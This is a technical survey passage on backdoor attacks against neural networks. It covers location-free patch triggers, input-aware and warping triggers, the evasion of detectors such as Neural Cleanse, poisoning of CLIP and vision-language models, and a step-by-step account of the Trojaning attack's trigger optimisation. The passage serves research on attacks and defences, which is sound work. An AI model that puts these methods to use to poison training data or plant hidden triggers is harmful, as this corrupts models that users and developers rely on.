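An attacker can choose a new position from the whole image for every poisoned example, rather than use a list of positions. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) tried this in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, before Salem and colleagues published their work. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) credits Salem and colleagues with the first effective dynamic backdoor, but this is true only if "dynamic" means that the trigger's pattern changes as well as its position.

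Saha and colleagues wanted to keep the trigger out of the training data. They took ordinary pictures of the target class and changed each pixel by less than 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They chose the changes so that these pictures produced activations in a late layer of the network similar to those produced by pictures of another class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on. At each step of this optimisation, they pasted the trigger at new random positions on newly selected source pictures. The poisoned pictures looked normal and had correct labels. The victim then trained a classifier to separate the two classes, using 800 clean pictures of the target class and 100 poisoned ones.

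The researchers tried a patch of 30 by 30 pixels at ten random positions on each source-class photograph, which measured 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy was 98% on clean photographs and about 40% on photographs with the patch, so the attack worked on roughly 60% of the latter. This success rate was far lower than in Salem and colleagues' experiments, and the task was much simpler, with only two classes. However, the attack worked at positions all over the image and on a network that had never received the trigger in training.

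Random placement works better when the attacker can show the network the trigger openly. *Explainability Matters* (2021) describes a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier, triggered by a small block of black pixels. The success rate was at least 96.3% whether the block was always in the centre during training or placed at random. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports a similar test on models that answer questions about pictures. Random placement in both training and testing lowered the success rate slightly for a plain magenta patch and raised it slightly for an optimised one. These models first run an object detector and then work from its description of each region, so a patch's position in the whole picture may matter less.

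Random placement requires more poisoned examples. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) measures this difference most clearly. The researchers trained CLIP-type models, which learn to represent each image and its caption by similar lists of numbers. They stamped a 16-by-16-pixel patch on some of the 3 million training images, each 224 by 224 pixels, and paired those images with captions that mentioned the target label. The patch was always in the top-left corner in half of the 80 training runs and at random positions in the other half. The researchers then measured how much more similar the model's representations of two images became when both images carried the patch.

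With only 75 poisoned images, corner placement gave a score of 2.5 and random placement a score close to zero, because the model had enough examples to recognise the patch in one place but too few to recognise it everywhere. Beyond about 300 poisoned images, random placement was much stronger. The researchers had expected it to be weaker whatever the number of poisoned images. The backdoor also worked equally well when they put the patch at random positions in the test images.

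This comes close to a location-free trigger in the strict sense. A patch of that size has 209 × 209 = 43,681 possible positions, and the researchers poisoned at most 1,500 images, so the stamps covered at most about 3.4% of the positions. Most of the test positions must have been new to the model, unless random cropping during training also moved the patches. But the new positions were close to the old ones. If 1,500 positions are scattered at random, the average test position is about three pixels from the nearest one.

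The poisoned images made up at most 0.05% of the data, while Salem and colleagues needed 30%. Comparing these percentages can mislead, because the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. In the CLIP experiments with the patch in the corner, 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in a dataset of 50,000 and in one of 3 million, and 30% of a small dataset may not be many examples. c-BaN's classifier also had to learn many changing patterns, while the CLIP attack used only one.

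*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) reports an attack on vision-language models that describe pictures. The researchers tested the trigger in each of the four corners, in the centre and at random positions, at four sizes from 15 to 30 pixels, and the attack remained effective in all 24 combinations. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same test, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The result is relevant to triggers that work in several places only if the researchers tested a single trained model at all the positions. If they trained a new model for each position, they showed only that an attacker can choose any position in advance, which is a much weaker finding.

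### Averaging over positions inside the network

An attacker might not need to vary the trigger's position if the network discards information about position. Koffas, Picek and Conti tested this in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling* (2022). They objected that Salem and colleagues' 30% share of poisoned data was unrealistic, and looked for networks in which a trigger trained in one place would work elsewhere without extra poisoning.

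Global average pooling replaces all of a filter's activations with their average. In the earlier example of a row of six pixels, the filter's activations were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 with the trigger in its trained position and 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 after the move. The average is 0.1 in both cases. A later layer that receives only this average gets the same input for both positions, so the trigger should work equally well in both.

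Koffas and colleagues trained networks with and without this kind of pooling, placing the trigger in one of three positions during training and testing it in all three. They repeated every experiment ten times. In the sound experiments, the networks learned to recognise spoken commands, and the trigger was a high tone lasting 0.15 seconds at the beginning, middle or end of the recording. In a large network, the tone worked only at its trained position without pooling, but at all three positions with pooling. In a small network, pooling often prevented the backdoor from forming. With 30 commands to recognise, the attack failed even at the trained position. The researchers think the small network had too little capacity left to learn from a few poisoned examples.

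The text experiments used film reviews, and the trigger was a string of five odd words. In two of the three network designs, average pooling made the trigger's position almost irrelevant, but the success rate never exceeded 65% unless the researchers kept training the network past the point where they would normally have stopped to prevent overfitting. The extra training raised it to as much as 85%. In the third design, position didn't matter even without average pooling, because an earlier layer picked out the strongest match anywhere in the review.

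The idea failed on CIFAR-10 images. The researchers stamped an eight-by-eight patch on 100 training images, in the upper-left corner, the lower-right corner or the middle. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time when the test position matched the training position. When the positions differed, pooling raised the success rate slightly in three cases, but only to 33%, and poisoning many more images hardly helped.

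The researchers explain this by arguing that the convolutional layers had already discarded the spatial information. But a network without that information should respond to the trigger anywhere. Another possible explanation is the zero padding around the edge of the image, which can make a patch in a corner produce different activations from one in the middle long before the averaging. Whatever the cause, pooling in the final layers isn't enough to make an image trigger work regardless of its position.

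### Detectors and segmentation models in 2025 and 2026

Recent attempts at location freedom mostly concern models that process whole scenes, where an attacker often has little control over the trigger's position.

*AnywhereDoor* (2025) gets around the model's sensitivity to position by tiling the entire image with a tiny generated patch, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. An object detector examines many parts of the image separately, and the tiling puts at least one copy of the patch in each part. However, the attacker has to alter the whole image, which a sticker on a wall can't do. Liu and colleagues write in *DETOUR* that *AnywhereDoor*'s trigger works at arbitrary locations, but they mark the attack as lacking that ability in their comparison table.

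*ConSeg* (2025) describes a trigger that works far from where it was placed in training. The attack targets semantic segmentation models, which give every pixel a label such as "road" or "person". The trigger is an object, such as a motorbike, cut out of another picture, and it makes the model label a rider's pixels as road. The researchers scaled street scenes to 256 by 256 pixels and poisoned 10% of them. They moved the trigger between 155 and 293 pixels from its training position, which takes it most of the way across the picture. At six distances the success rate ranged from 94.05% to 98.59%, compared with 94.54% for the standard attack.

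The slightly better results at some of the new positions don't show that moving the trigger helps, because few test images had a suitable place for it. At 230 pixels, only two did, so that result is very unreliable. Still, none of the six distances produced the collapse seen in small image classifiers. The trigger also worked on different backgrounds, with success rates from 89.24% on road to 95.66% on buildings, although in training it had always been on unlabelled areas. A segmentation model has to recognise a car wherever it appears, and it may well learn to recognise a motorbike trigger in the same way.

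In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues trained an object detector with the trigger at positions drawn from the whole image. A preliminary experiment isolated the effect of adding positions. A patch trained in one place had an average success rate of 5.9% over the whole image. Alternating between two places during training raised the average to between 17.4% and 47.43%, depending on the pair. When the two places were far apart, the trigger was still weak at positions distant from both. This fits the pattern in the CLIP experiments, where dense random placement left few positions far from a trained one.

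In the full attack, with the mug as the trigger, the success rate averaged across the image ranged from 79.07% to 99.60% for the six attack goals. The researchers tested the trigger only every 50 pixels, but the training didn't favour the tested positions. The training also varied the mug's size and viewing angle, so the gain over a fixed patch doesn't come from the varied positions alone.

The attack poisoned 30% of the training images to relabel objects and 70% to make them disappear, so it is realistic only for someone who controls the training. For five of the goals, the detector lost little accuracy on clean images. Its mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, stayed above 70, compared with 72.24 for the clean model. For one of the two goals that make the detector report nonexistent objects, the score fell to 64.44, while a fixed patch with the same goal left it at 71.54.

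## Triggers computed separately for each input

Salem and colleagues' patterns vary from one use to the next but don't depend on the image. A patch of Random Backdoor's noise that works on a photograph of a ship should therefore work equally well on a photograph of a dog. A defender who finds one patch can check it by trying it on clean images.

In Nguyen and Tran's 2020 attack, a generator computes each trigger from the image that will carry it, and the classifier is trained to ignore that trigger on any other image. They argue that most defences of the time depended on a universal trigger, because those defences found a candidate trigger and then confirmed it by adding it to clean images. They designed their attack to make this check fail.

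### Diversity and non-reusability

By their first definition, an attack is input-aware if a function g computes every trigger from the clean image: t = g(x). This demands very little on its own, since a function that returns the same white square for every image would also qualify. Nguyen and Tran therefore add two conditions and call an attack that meets both "strict". The condition they call diversity is that some number ε above zero exists for which

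‖g(x_j) − g(x_i)‖ / ‖x_j − x_i‖ > ε  for every pair of different images

The numerator is the distance between the two triggers and the denominator is the distance between the two images. Different images must therefore have different triggers, but the difference can be tiny because ε can be as small as the attacker likes.

The other condition is non-reusability:

f(B(x_i, g(x_j))) = y_i  for every pair of different images

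Here f is the classifier, B is the step that stamps a trigger onto an image, and y_i is the correct label of image i. If the attacker puts image j's trigger on image i, the classifier must still output y_i.

Non-reusability requires some diversity. If a car image and a frog image had the same trigger, the classifier would have to give the stamped car both the target label, because the trigger is the car's own, and the label "car", because the trigger is also the frog's. Diverse triggers can still be reusable, since a thousand triggers can all look different and each work on every image.

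### One pair of images in three modes

The generator is an encoder-decoder, a network that compresses an image into a compact form and expands this into a pattern of the original size. It starts from the image, whereas BaN's generator starts from random numbers. According to the paper's supplement, a second network of the same design produces the mask, so the pixels that the trigger covers can also change from image to image. The researchers train this second network first and then freeze it.

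Suppose x is a photograph of a car, x' is a photograph of a frog, and the target label is "airplane". The generator computes a trigger t from the car and a trigger t' from the frog. The training program then chooses one of three modes at random:

| Mode | Image given to the classifier | Label used in training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The car with no trigger | Car | 80% |
| Attack | The car with its own trigger, t | Airplane | 10% |
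| Cross-trigger | The car with the frog's trigger, t' | Car | 10% |

In both the attack and cross-trigger modes, the picture of the car has a generated pattern on it, but the labels differ. To get both right, the classifier has to learn to tell whether the pattern was generated for that picture, because detecting that a pattern is present isn't enough.

The classification loss, L_cla, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's answer and the label in the table. Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss, which the program computes from the same pair of images in every mode:

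L_div = ‖x − x'‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x')‖

This is the ratio from the diversity condition turned upside down. If the images are 10 units apart and their triggers are 2 units apart, the loss is 5. Moving the triggers to 5 units apart lowers it to 2, and as they become identical it grows without limit. The total objective is

L_total = L_cla + λ_div · L_div

where λ_div sets the weight of the diversity loss. The researchers set it to 1. If the program picks the cross-trigger mode and the classifier gives "car" a probability of only 0.1, L_cla is about 2.30. With a diversity loss of 5, the total is 7.30.

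Training adjusts both networks to lower this total, although the diversity loss affects only the generator because it doesn't depend on the classifier. The generator learns in attack mode to make patterns that cause their own image to be classified as "airplane", and in cross-trigger mode to make patterns that don't change the labels given to other images. Training took about 600 passes through the data.

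### How closely the trained networks met the definition

Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly when they carry another image's trigger. An attacker who wants non-reusable triggers wants it to be high. These are the results for a single target label, with GTSRB being a set of German traffic signs:

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
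| Clean accuracy | 99.54% | 94.65% | 99.27% |
| Attack success rate | 99.54% | 99.32% | 99.84% |
| Cross-trigger accuracy | 95.25% | 88.16% | 96.80% |

The test images were new to both networks, so the classifier was recognising triggers it had never received in training.

The definition requires a correct answer for every pair of images, and an accuracy of 88.16% only approximates this. No real classifier could meet the definition exactly, and this one mislabels 5.35% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Adding another image's trigger raises the error rate to 11.84%. Some of those errors may be labels other than "airplane", so the accuracy doesn't show how often such a trigger activated the backdoor.

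When Nguyen and Tran raised the share of cross-trigger examples in training from 2.5% to 50%, cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80% to 93%. They also trained a version in which the target for each class is the next class. Its success rates were slightly lower, ranging from 93.16% on CIFAR-10 to 98.47% on MNIST, probably because the network has to identify the true class before it can output the next one. Its cross-trigger accuracy was between 89.40% and 94.34%.

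A mild blur cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 69.30% but left the single-target attack's success rate at 99.61%. The researchers give no cross-trigger accuracy for blurred images, so a trigger made for one image may have started to work on others. When each class had a different target, the same blur cut the attack's success rate to 66.63%.

### Training without the cross-trigger mode

To test whether the cross-trigger mode was necessary, Nguyen and Tran trained the CIFAR-10 attack without it but kept the diversity loss. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate stayed the same, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10%, because almost any trigger now worked on almost any image. A classifier that always gave the same answer would also score 10%, since the test set has ten equally common classes.

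The researchers then ran Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for one small pattern that makes a model give every image the same label. It flags models with an anomaly index above 2, and this model scored 9.43. The full attack stayed below the threshold.

Varying the triggers was therefore not enough to hide the backdoor. The diversity loss kept the triggers different, but the classifier had evidently learned to respond to a feature they shared, and a single pattern with that feature could activate the backdoor on any image.

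Removing only the diversity loss caused training to fail. The generator produced the same pattern for every image, so the attack and cross-trigger modes assigned different labels to the same input, and accuracy stayed at 10% in all three tests. With both parts removed, training succeeded but produced an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

This is strong evidence about one attack on one dataset, tested with one detector. Detectors don't always catch reusable triggers. Salem and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse did not flag their backdoored models, but they had put a backdoor on every label, which they think made detection harder.

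### What non-reusable triggers cost the attacker

Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker can print their square patches and stick them on an object. This is harder with Nguyen and Tran's patterns because they are scattered across the image. Another problem is that the attacker needs the image to compute the trigger, but a camera takes the picture only after the sticker is in place.

If a defender captures a triggered image, Salem and colleagues' attacker can make a new trigger for the same picture, while Nguyen and Tran's generator always computes the same one. But the defender learns much less about other pictures from the captured trigger if it is non-reusable.

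Nguyen and Tran's attacker also needs full control of training, to run the generator alongside the classifier and use the special losses. Salem and colleagues' attacks can work with poisoned data alone.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) shows how much this access can matter. In its attack, QURA, the attacker lacks the usual control over training and plants a backdoor while converting a model's weights to less precise numbers. The researchers relaxed their own rules and used extra labelled data to train a trigger generator. Even then, input-dependent triggers succeeded only 14.48% of the time when a trigger made for one image was required not to work on another. They blame the small dataset and the poorly trained generator.

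### Image warping

A patch can be placed in different parts of an image because it is smaller than the image. A trigger that changes the whole image has only one possible position, so "location-free" is not a useful description of it. Salem and colleagues also made such a trigger by enlarging c-BaN's trigger to the size of the image and blending it in faintly.

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight distortion of the image as the trigger. The attacker lays a grid of four by four points over the image and gives each point a small random shift. Interpolating between these shifts produces a smooth warping field M, which gives a shift for every pixel. Each pixel of the triggered image then takes its value from a slightly different point in the original:

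B(x) = W(x, M)

where W is the warping operation. This trigger doesn't fit the stamping formula, because it has no pattern separate from the image.

WaNet warps every image with the same field, M. The changes in pixel values depend on the picture, since warping a car moves different edges from warping a frog, but anyone who recovered M could activate the backdoor on any image. WaNet is a whole-image attack, but its trigger is not strictly input-aware.

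Ordinary backdoor training again produced a model that Neural Cleanse could detect, because the network had learned small pixel-level traces left by the warping process instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran corrected this by adding a "noise mode", in which 20% of training images receive a randomly altered version of the warp and keep their correct labels. Like the cross-trigger mode for generated patterns, this trains the network not to activate the backdoor on inputs that only resemble triggered ones. Xu and colleagues later used the same idea, giving correct labels to images rotated by the wrong amount.

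On CIFAR-10, the trained network correctly labelled 94.15% of clean images, gave the target label to 99.55% of images with the chosen warp, and correctly labelled 93.55% of those with an altered warp. Across eight networks, each trained with a different random field, the attack had an average success rate of 99.40%, so the attacker doesn't need to search for a good warp. The researchers also displayed 50 digitally warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack still worked on 96% of them.

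### A hidden message in every image

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, describe an attack called ISSBA. An encoder hides a short string, such as the name of the target label, in faint noise across the whole image. A decoder learns to recover the string, which forces the encoder to keep it readable. The noise serves as the trigger, and the same string produces different noise in different images.

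The attacker then adds some encoded images with the target label to the training data and needs no further access. With 10% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of images in a 200-class subset of ImageNet and on 100% in a face-recognition set of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Poisoning 2% of the images was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets.

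Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if any two images have different triggers. This is close to Nguyen and Tran's diversity condition, but it doesn't require triggers to be non-reusable. When Li and colleagues added the noise computed for one image to another, the attack still worked 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% in face recognition. They suggest that the noise transfers between faces because faces have similar features.

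Later papers often blur this distinction. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which presents a defence, defines a dynamic trigger as one that fails on other inputs, then counts ISSBA among the dynamic attacks, although ISSBA doesn't meet that definition on faces. *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), however, criticises an earlier sample-specific attack for triggers that work on other images, and claims that its own triggers don't.

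### When the trigger works without a backdoor

Another difficulty is that a trigger computed for each image might succeed without any backdoor. Ordinary neural networks are already vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to mislead the network.

*Fully Hidden Dynamic Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Narisada, Hidano and Fukushima, 2023) describes an attack that alters each image slightly so that its activations inside the network resemble those of an image from the target class. The attack also poisons the training data with altered target-class images that keep their correct labels. In a two-class ImageNet test, it succeeded 100% of the time with 6.25% of the data poisoned, and 99% of the time with no poisoning. The researchers say that their method becomes an adversarial example when there is no poisoned data, and they treat this as an advantage.

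The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites the paper as an example of recent backdoors with dynamic, invisible triggers and high success rates, but in this test the high rate hardly depended on a backdoor. A fair test of any per-image trigger should include a cleanly trained network. Li and colleagues report success rates of 0.0% and 0.1% for such networks on their two datasets, so ISSBA seems to depend on its backdoor.

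### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks extend per-image triggers to new kinds of model and data, but not all of them prevent a trigger made for one input from working on another. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) keeps this restriction and applies the clean, attack and cross-trigger modes to networks built from quantum circuits. It scales each trigger to the range of values in its input so that early, untrained triggers don't disrupt training.

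*CUBA* (2025) trains its generator together with the classifier, as Nguyen and Tran did. Its loss balances clean accuracy and attack performance with a penalty for visible changes to the image, but has no term for whether one image's trigger works on other images. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applies hidden-message triggers like ISSBA's to models inside phone apps.

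*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) computes a separate trigger for each sensor recording. It reports success rates above 90% on a dataset of walking patterns and above 95% on two others. The researchers plot the triggers, observe that each is unique, and suggest that defences based on fixed patterns may miss the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran's ablation gives reason to doubt this, because Neural Cleanse caught their model even though its triggers also varied. Adding one recording's trigger to a different recording would be a better test than comparing how the triggers look.

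*Beyond Small Patches* (September 2026) presents TRIM, a defence that looks for suspicious regions in an input and cleans them. TRIM was less effective against input-aware triggers than against other kinds. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of input-aware triggers from 98.12% to 16.34%, compared with a drop from 97.17% to 3.30% for a single fixed trigger and from 91.56% to 3.45% for two triggers used together. The researchers explain that patterns specific to one image are less likely to match the trigger representations TRIM has stored, and are harder to isolate by region.

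## How a trigger is optimised to excite chosen neurons

The attacker in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* has a finished network but not its training images. The network already links its usual inputs strongly to their labels, and retraining it without the original data can damage those links before a new link from the trigger to the target label is strong enough to override them. Liu and colleagues therefore compute a trigger that already produces a strong response inside the network, then connect that response to the target label.

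Their main example is VGG-FACE, a network with 38 layers that labels a photograph of a face as one of 2,622 people. After the attack, it labels almost any face with the trigger on it as the actor A. J. Buckley. The attacker works in five steps:

1. Choose a mask, which fixes the trigger's shape and position.
2. Choose a neuron in one of the network's internal layers.
3. Optimise the pixels inside the mask until they give that neuron a high activation.
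4. Use the network itself to construct a substitute training image for every label.
5. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron on the substitute images, with and without the trigger.

### Choosing the mask and the neuron

Liu and colleagues tried three masks: a square, the outline of the Apple logo and a watermark that spreads across the whole picture.

The attacker then picks an internal layer and scores each neuron t in it by adding up the sizes of its incoming weights, ignoring their signs:

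S_t = |w_1,t| + |w_2,t| + … + |w_n,t|

Here w_j,t is the weight from neuron j in the previous layer to neuron t. The attacker chooses the neuron with the highest score. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) describes the same rule as picking the largest L1 norm, which is a sum of absolute values.

The rule came from trial and error. For some neurons, Liu and colleagues could not find pixel values that brought the activation close to its target, even after very many steps. Those neurons had unusually small weights connecting them to the neighbouring layers.

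The paper's overview describes the selected neurons as strongly connected to the trigger region, but the mask doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose two neurons receive four pixels directly, and the mask covers pixels 2 and 4:

```
            pixel 1   pixel 2   pixel 3   pixel 4   all weights   weights under the mask
neuron A      0.5        2        −1         1          4.5                 3
neuron B      3          0        −3         0          6                   0
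```

The rule measures how well connected a neuron is overall, so it picks neuron B, because 6 is more than 4.5, even though no trigger under this mask can affect that neuron. In their examples, Liu and colleagues chose neuron 81 of the face model for three different masks, and neuron 263 of an age-recognition model for the same three masks, as we would expect if the choice didn't depend on the mask.

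This may matter little in a deep layer, where each neuron's activation depends on most of the picture. Ignoring the weights' signs could be a bigger problem, because a layer that follows a ReLU receives only zeros and positive numbers, so a large negative weight can only lower a neuron's sum. A neuron could therefore get the highest score from its negative weights and still be very hard to excite. The rule also uses only one layer's weights. The researchers acknowledge that this may misjudge a neuron's connections through the whole network, but report that it works well enough in practice.

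### Computing the pixels

The program sets the pixels inside the mask to random values and all the others to 0. It feeds this input through the network as far as the chosen layer and computes a cost:

C = (v − a)²

where a is the chosen neuron's activation and v is the value the attacker wants it to have. If the attacker has chosen several neurons, the program adds up their costs. It then calculates the gradient of the cost for every pixel, multiplies the gradient by the mask M so that only the trigger's pixels can change, and takes a step:

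x ← x − r · (M ∘ ∂C/∂x)

Here x is the input, r is the step size, and ∘ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The program repeats this step until the cost falls below a threshold or the number of steps reaches a maximum.

Suppose neuron A from the example has a bias of 0, pixels 2 and 4 both start at 0.1, the target activation is 10, and r is 0.05. The activation starts at 2 · 0.1 + 1 · 0.1 = 0.3, which is 9.7 short of the target. The gradient for each pixel is −2 · 9.7 = −19.4 times the pixel's weight.

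```
                       pixel 1   pixel 2   pixel 3   pixel 4   activation
weight                   0.5        2        −1         1
start                    0          0.1       0         0.1        0.3
gradient of the cost    −9.7      −38.8      19.4     −19.4
gradient after mask      0        −38.8       0       −19.4
after one step           0          2.04      0         1.07       5.15
```

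The step adds 0.05 · 38.8 = 1.94 to pixel 2 and 0.05 · 19.4 = 0.97 to pixel 4. The activation rises from 0.3 to 5.15, and the error falls by half, from 9.7 to 4.85. Another step would halve the error again and bring the activation to about 7.58.

However, an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1 can't contain a pixel of 2.04. If the program caps both pixels at 1, the activation can't exceed 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3, no matter how many steps the program takes. The published algorithm doesn't include a cap, but storing the trigger as an image imposes one.

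The optimisation doesn't always reach its target activation, and it doesn't need to. In the paper's illustration, the attacker aims for an activation of 100 and gets 10. The researchers consider this large enough, since a plain logo produces only 0.1. Their triggers for the face model's three masks raised neuron 81's activation to 94.89, 107.07 and 128.77. In the age model, neuron 263's activation ranged from 27.94 to 60.09.

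A real network has many layers between the pixels and the chosen neuron, and the program must carry the gradient back through all of them. The activation no longer rises in proportion to the pixels, so gradient descent may settle on a pattern that small changes can't improve, even though a very different pattern would work better.

The result also depends on where the mask is. In the example, suppose the attacker sets pixels 2 and 4 to 1, for an activation of 3, and then moves the trigger one place to the left. The bright pixels are now multiplied by the weights 0.5 and −1, so the sum is −0.5 and a ReLU outputs 0. Liu and colleagues don't report the effect of moving a finished patch to another part of a face, but the optimisation does nothing to make it work there.

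### Constructing substitute training images

The attacker must retrain the network on images of everyone it can recognise, or the network will lose the ability to recognise them. The attacker obtains substitutes for these images by model inversion, which uses a trained model to find an input that the model assigns to a given label.

For the face model, the program starts from the average of many faces in an unrelated public dataset. It then adjusts the whole picture by gradient descent to reduce the loss (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives to one person. In the researchers' illustration, p rises from 0.1 to 1, so the loss falls from 0.81 to 0. The program repeats this for each of the 2,622 labels.

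Most of the resulting pictures look nothing like the people they represent, but Liu and colleagues report that networks retrained on them are about as accurate as networks retrained on the original photographs. This is plausible, because a picture only has to produce the right activations to preserve the network's answers during retraining.

Gradient descent tends to produce speckled pictures with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a network might learn to rely on the speckles. After each step, the program therefore replaces the picture x with a smoother picture y, which it chooses to minimise

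½ · Σ (x_n − y_n)² + λ · V(y)

V(y) = Σ √[(y_i+1,j − y_i,j)² + (y_i,j+1 − y_i,j)²]

The first part grows as y moves further from x. V, usually called the total variation, grows with the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. The constant λ sets the weight given to smoothness.

For a single row of pixels, V is the sum of the sizes of the jumps from one pixel to the next. Let x be 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and let λ be 0.1. If the program leaves the row unchanged, the first part is 0 and V is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the total is 0 + 0.1 · 1.2 = 0.12. For the smoother row 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, the first part is ½ · (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.03 and V is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the total is 0.03 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.09. The program chooses the smoother row because its total is lower.

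The backdoored face model correctly identified 71.4% of ordinary photographs with smoothing and 69.7% without it. (The paper's text gives the difference as 2.7 percentage points, but these figures differ by 1.7.) Smoothing had almost no effect on the backdoor, which worked on 98.5% of triggered photographs with smoothing and 98.9% without.

### Retraining the later layers

The attacker now makes two training examples from each substitute image. The plain image keeps its label, and a copy with the trigger gets the target label. The attacker then retrains the model from its original weights, changing only the layers after the chosen neuron. This saves time and leaves the trigger's effect on the neuron unchanged.

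The paper's illustration shows why a high activation helps. The trigger raises the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, and retraining raises the weight between this neuron and the target label from 0.5 to 1. If the neuron feeds directly into the label's score, the extra weight adds 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 to the score of an ordinary image and 0.5 · 10 = 5 to the score of a triggered one. Retraining can offset the 0.05 by slightly lowering other weights that lead to the target label.

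Now suppose a plain logo raises the activation only from 0.1 to 0.2. To add 5 to the score of an image with the logo, retraining would have to raise the weight by 25, which would also add 2.5 to the score of every ordinary image. Liu and colleagues argue that an arbitrary logo has this kind of small effect on most neurons, so retraining has to enlarge many weights and can't easily compensate for them all.

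Docena and colleagues describe the weights in the same way, and use the pattern of enlarged and reduced weights to design inputs that reveal tampering. Wang, Yao and colleagues write in *Neural Cleanse* that the stronger connection between the trigger and internal neurons lets the attacker install an effective backdoor with fewer training samples. They also reproduced the attack to test their detector.

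The argument against arbitrary triggers can't apply to every attacker, since BadNets uses them with great success. The attacker in BadNets has the real training images and can retrain every layer, so the network can develop new neurons that detect a yellow square. Liu and colleagues' attacker retrains only the last part of the network, on one artificial image per label, and so has to use the neurons that are already there.

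### How long the attack takes

Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack can put a backdoor in a very complex model within a single day, but by their own timings it took longer than that for the face model. The table gives their figures in minutes, with totals added.

| Model | Computing the trigger | Constructing the images | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 12.7 | 5,000 | 218 | About 3.6 days |
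| Speech recognition | 2.9 | 400 | 21 | About 7 hours |
| Age recognition | 2.5 | 350 | 61 | About 7 hours |
| Sentence attitude | 0.5 | 100 | 4 | Under 2 hours |
| Driving | 1 | 100 | 2 | Under 2 hours |

Constructing the face images alone took about three and a half days, and Liu and colleagues describe the time for this model as "several days" in their conference slides. The claim holds for the other four models.

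The face model took so long because it has 2,622 labels, and each took nearly two minutes. An attacker has to produce the images only once per model and could then reuse them with another trigger or target, which would take under four hours each time. The researchers used an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor, so the attack needed only modest hardware in 2018 and could run faster on a more powerful machine.

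### Designs that failed

Liu and colleagues had tried several simpler methods on the face model, which correctly identified about 78% of ordinary photographs before any attack. They tested each version on photographs of people the model had been trained to recognise.

They first tried incremental learning, which adds new abilities to a model while changing its weights as little as possible. They put the trigger on photographs of new people from a different dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and trained the model on these without any substitute images. The backdoor worked on 99% of the new people but on only 36% of the people the model was originally trained to recognise, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 4.5 points to 73.5%.

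The trigger is less effective on faces the model was trained to recognise, because the model already classifies them with high confidence. In the researchers' demonstration, the original model identified one such actress with a probability of 0.99, while its top predictions for two celebrities it hadn't been trained to recognise had probabilities of 0.33 and 0.05. Incremental learning makes only small changes to the weights, and these weren't enough to override the high-confidence predictions.

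For another method, the researchers assumed that the attacker had some of the original data. They took larger and larger subsets of it, trained a backdoored model on each, and fitted a curve to how the weights changed as the data grew. They then extended the curve to predict the weights the full dataset would produce. A straight line gave a model with 39% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 80% success on triggered ones. An exponential curve gave 64% accuracy and 68% success, and a quadratic curve gave 1% for both. The researchers conclude that simple curves can't capture how a network's weights depend on its data.

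They also tried their eventual method in reverse, starting with an arbitrary trigger, such as a company logo, and searching for neurons whose activations changed by more than a set amount on most images when the trigger was added. Then they increased the weights from those neurons to the labels in the last layer. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 65%, and the backdoor worked on only 64% of those with the trigger. Many neurons responded a little to the trigger, but usually none responded much more than the rest. This is the best direct evidence for computing the trigger from the neuron, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they edited the weights directly instead of retraining the model on substitute images.

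### Which neuron to excite

Two tests on the face model compare different target neurons for the optimisation. The first pair of rows below compares the neuron the researchers' rule selected with one they picked at random. The second pair compares an internal neuron with the output neuron for the target label.

| The trigger excites | Activation reached | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Success on known people | Success on strangers |
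|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 81, selected by the rule | 107.06 | 71.7% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Neuron 11, picked at random | 0 | 57.3% | 47.4% | 99.7% |
| An internal neuron | 107.06 | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| The output neuron | 0.987 | 78.0% | 18.7% | 39.7% |

The optimisation failed on neuron 11, whose activation stayed at 0, possibly because of the ReLU. While a neuron's sum is well below zero, small changes to the pixels leave its output at zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction for changing the pixels. If this happened, the trigger's pixels never moved from their random starting values, and the test compared a computed trigger with a patch of noise.

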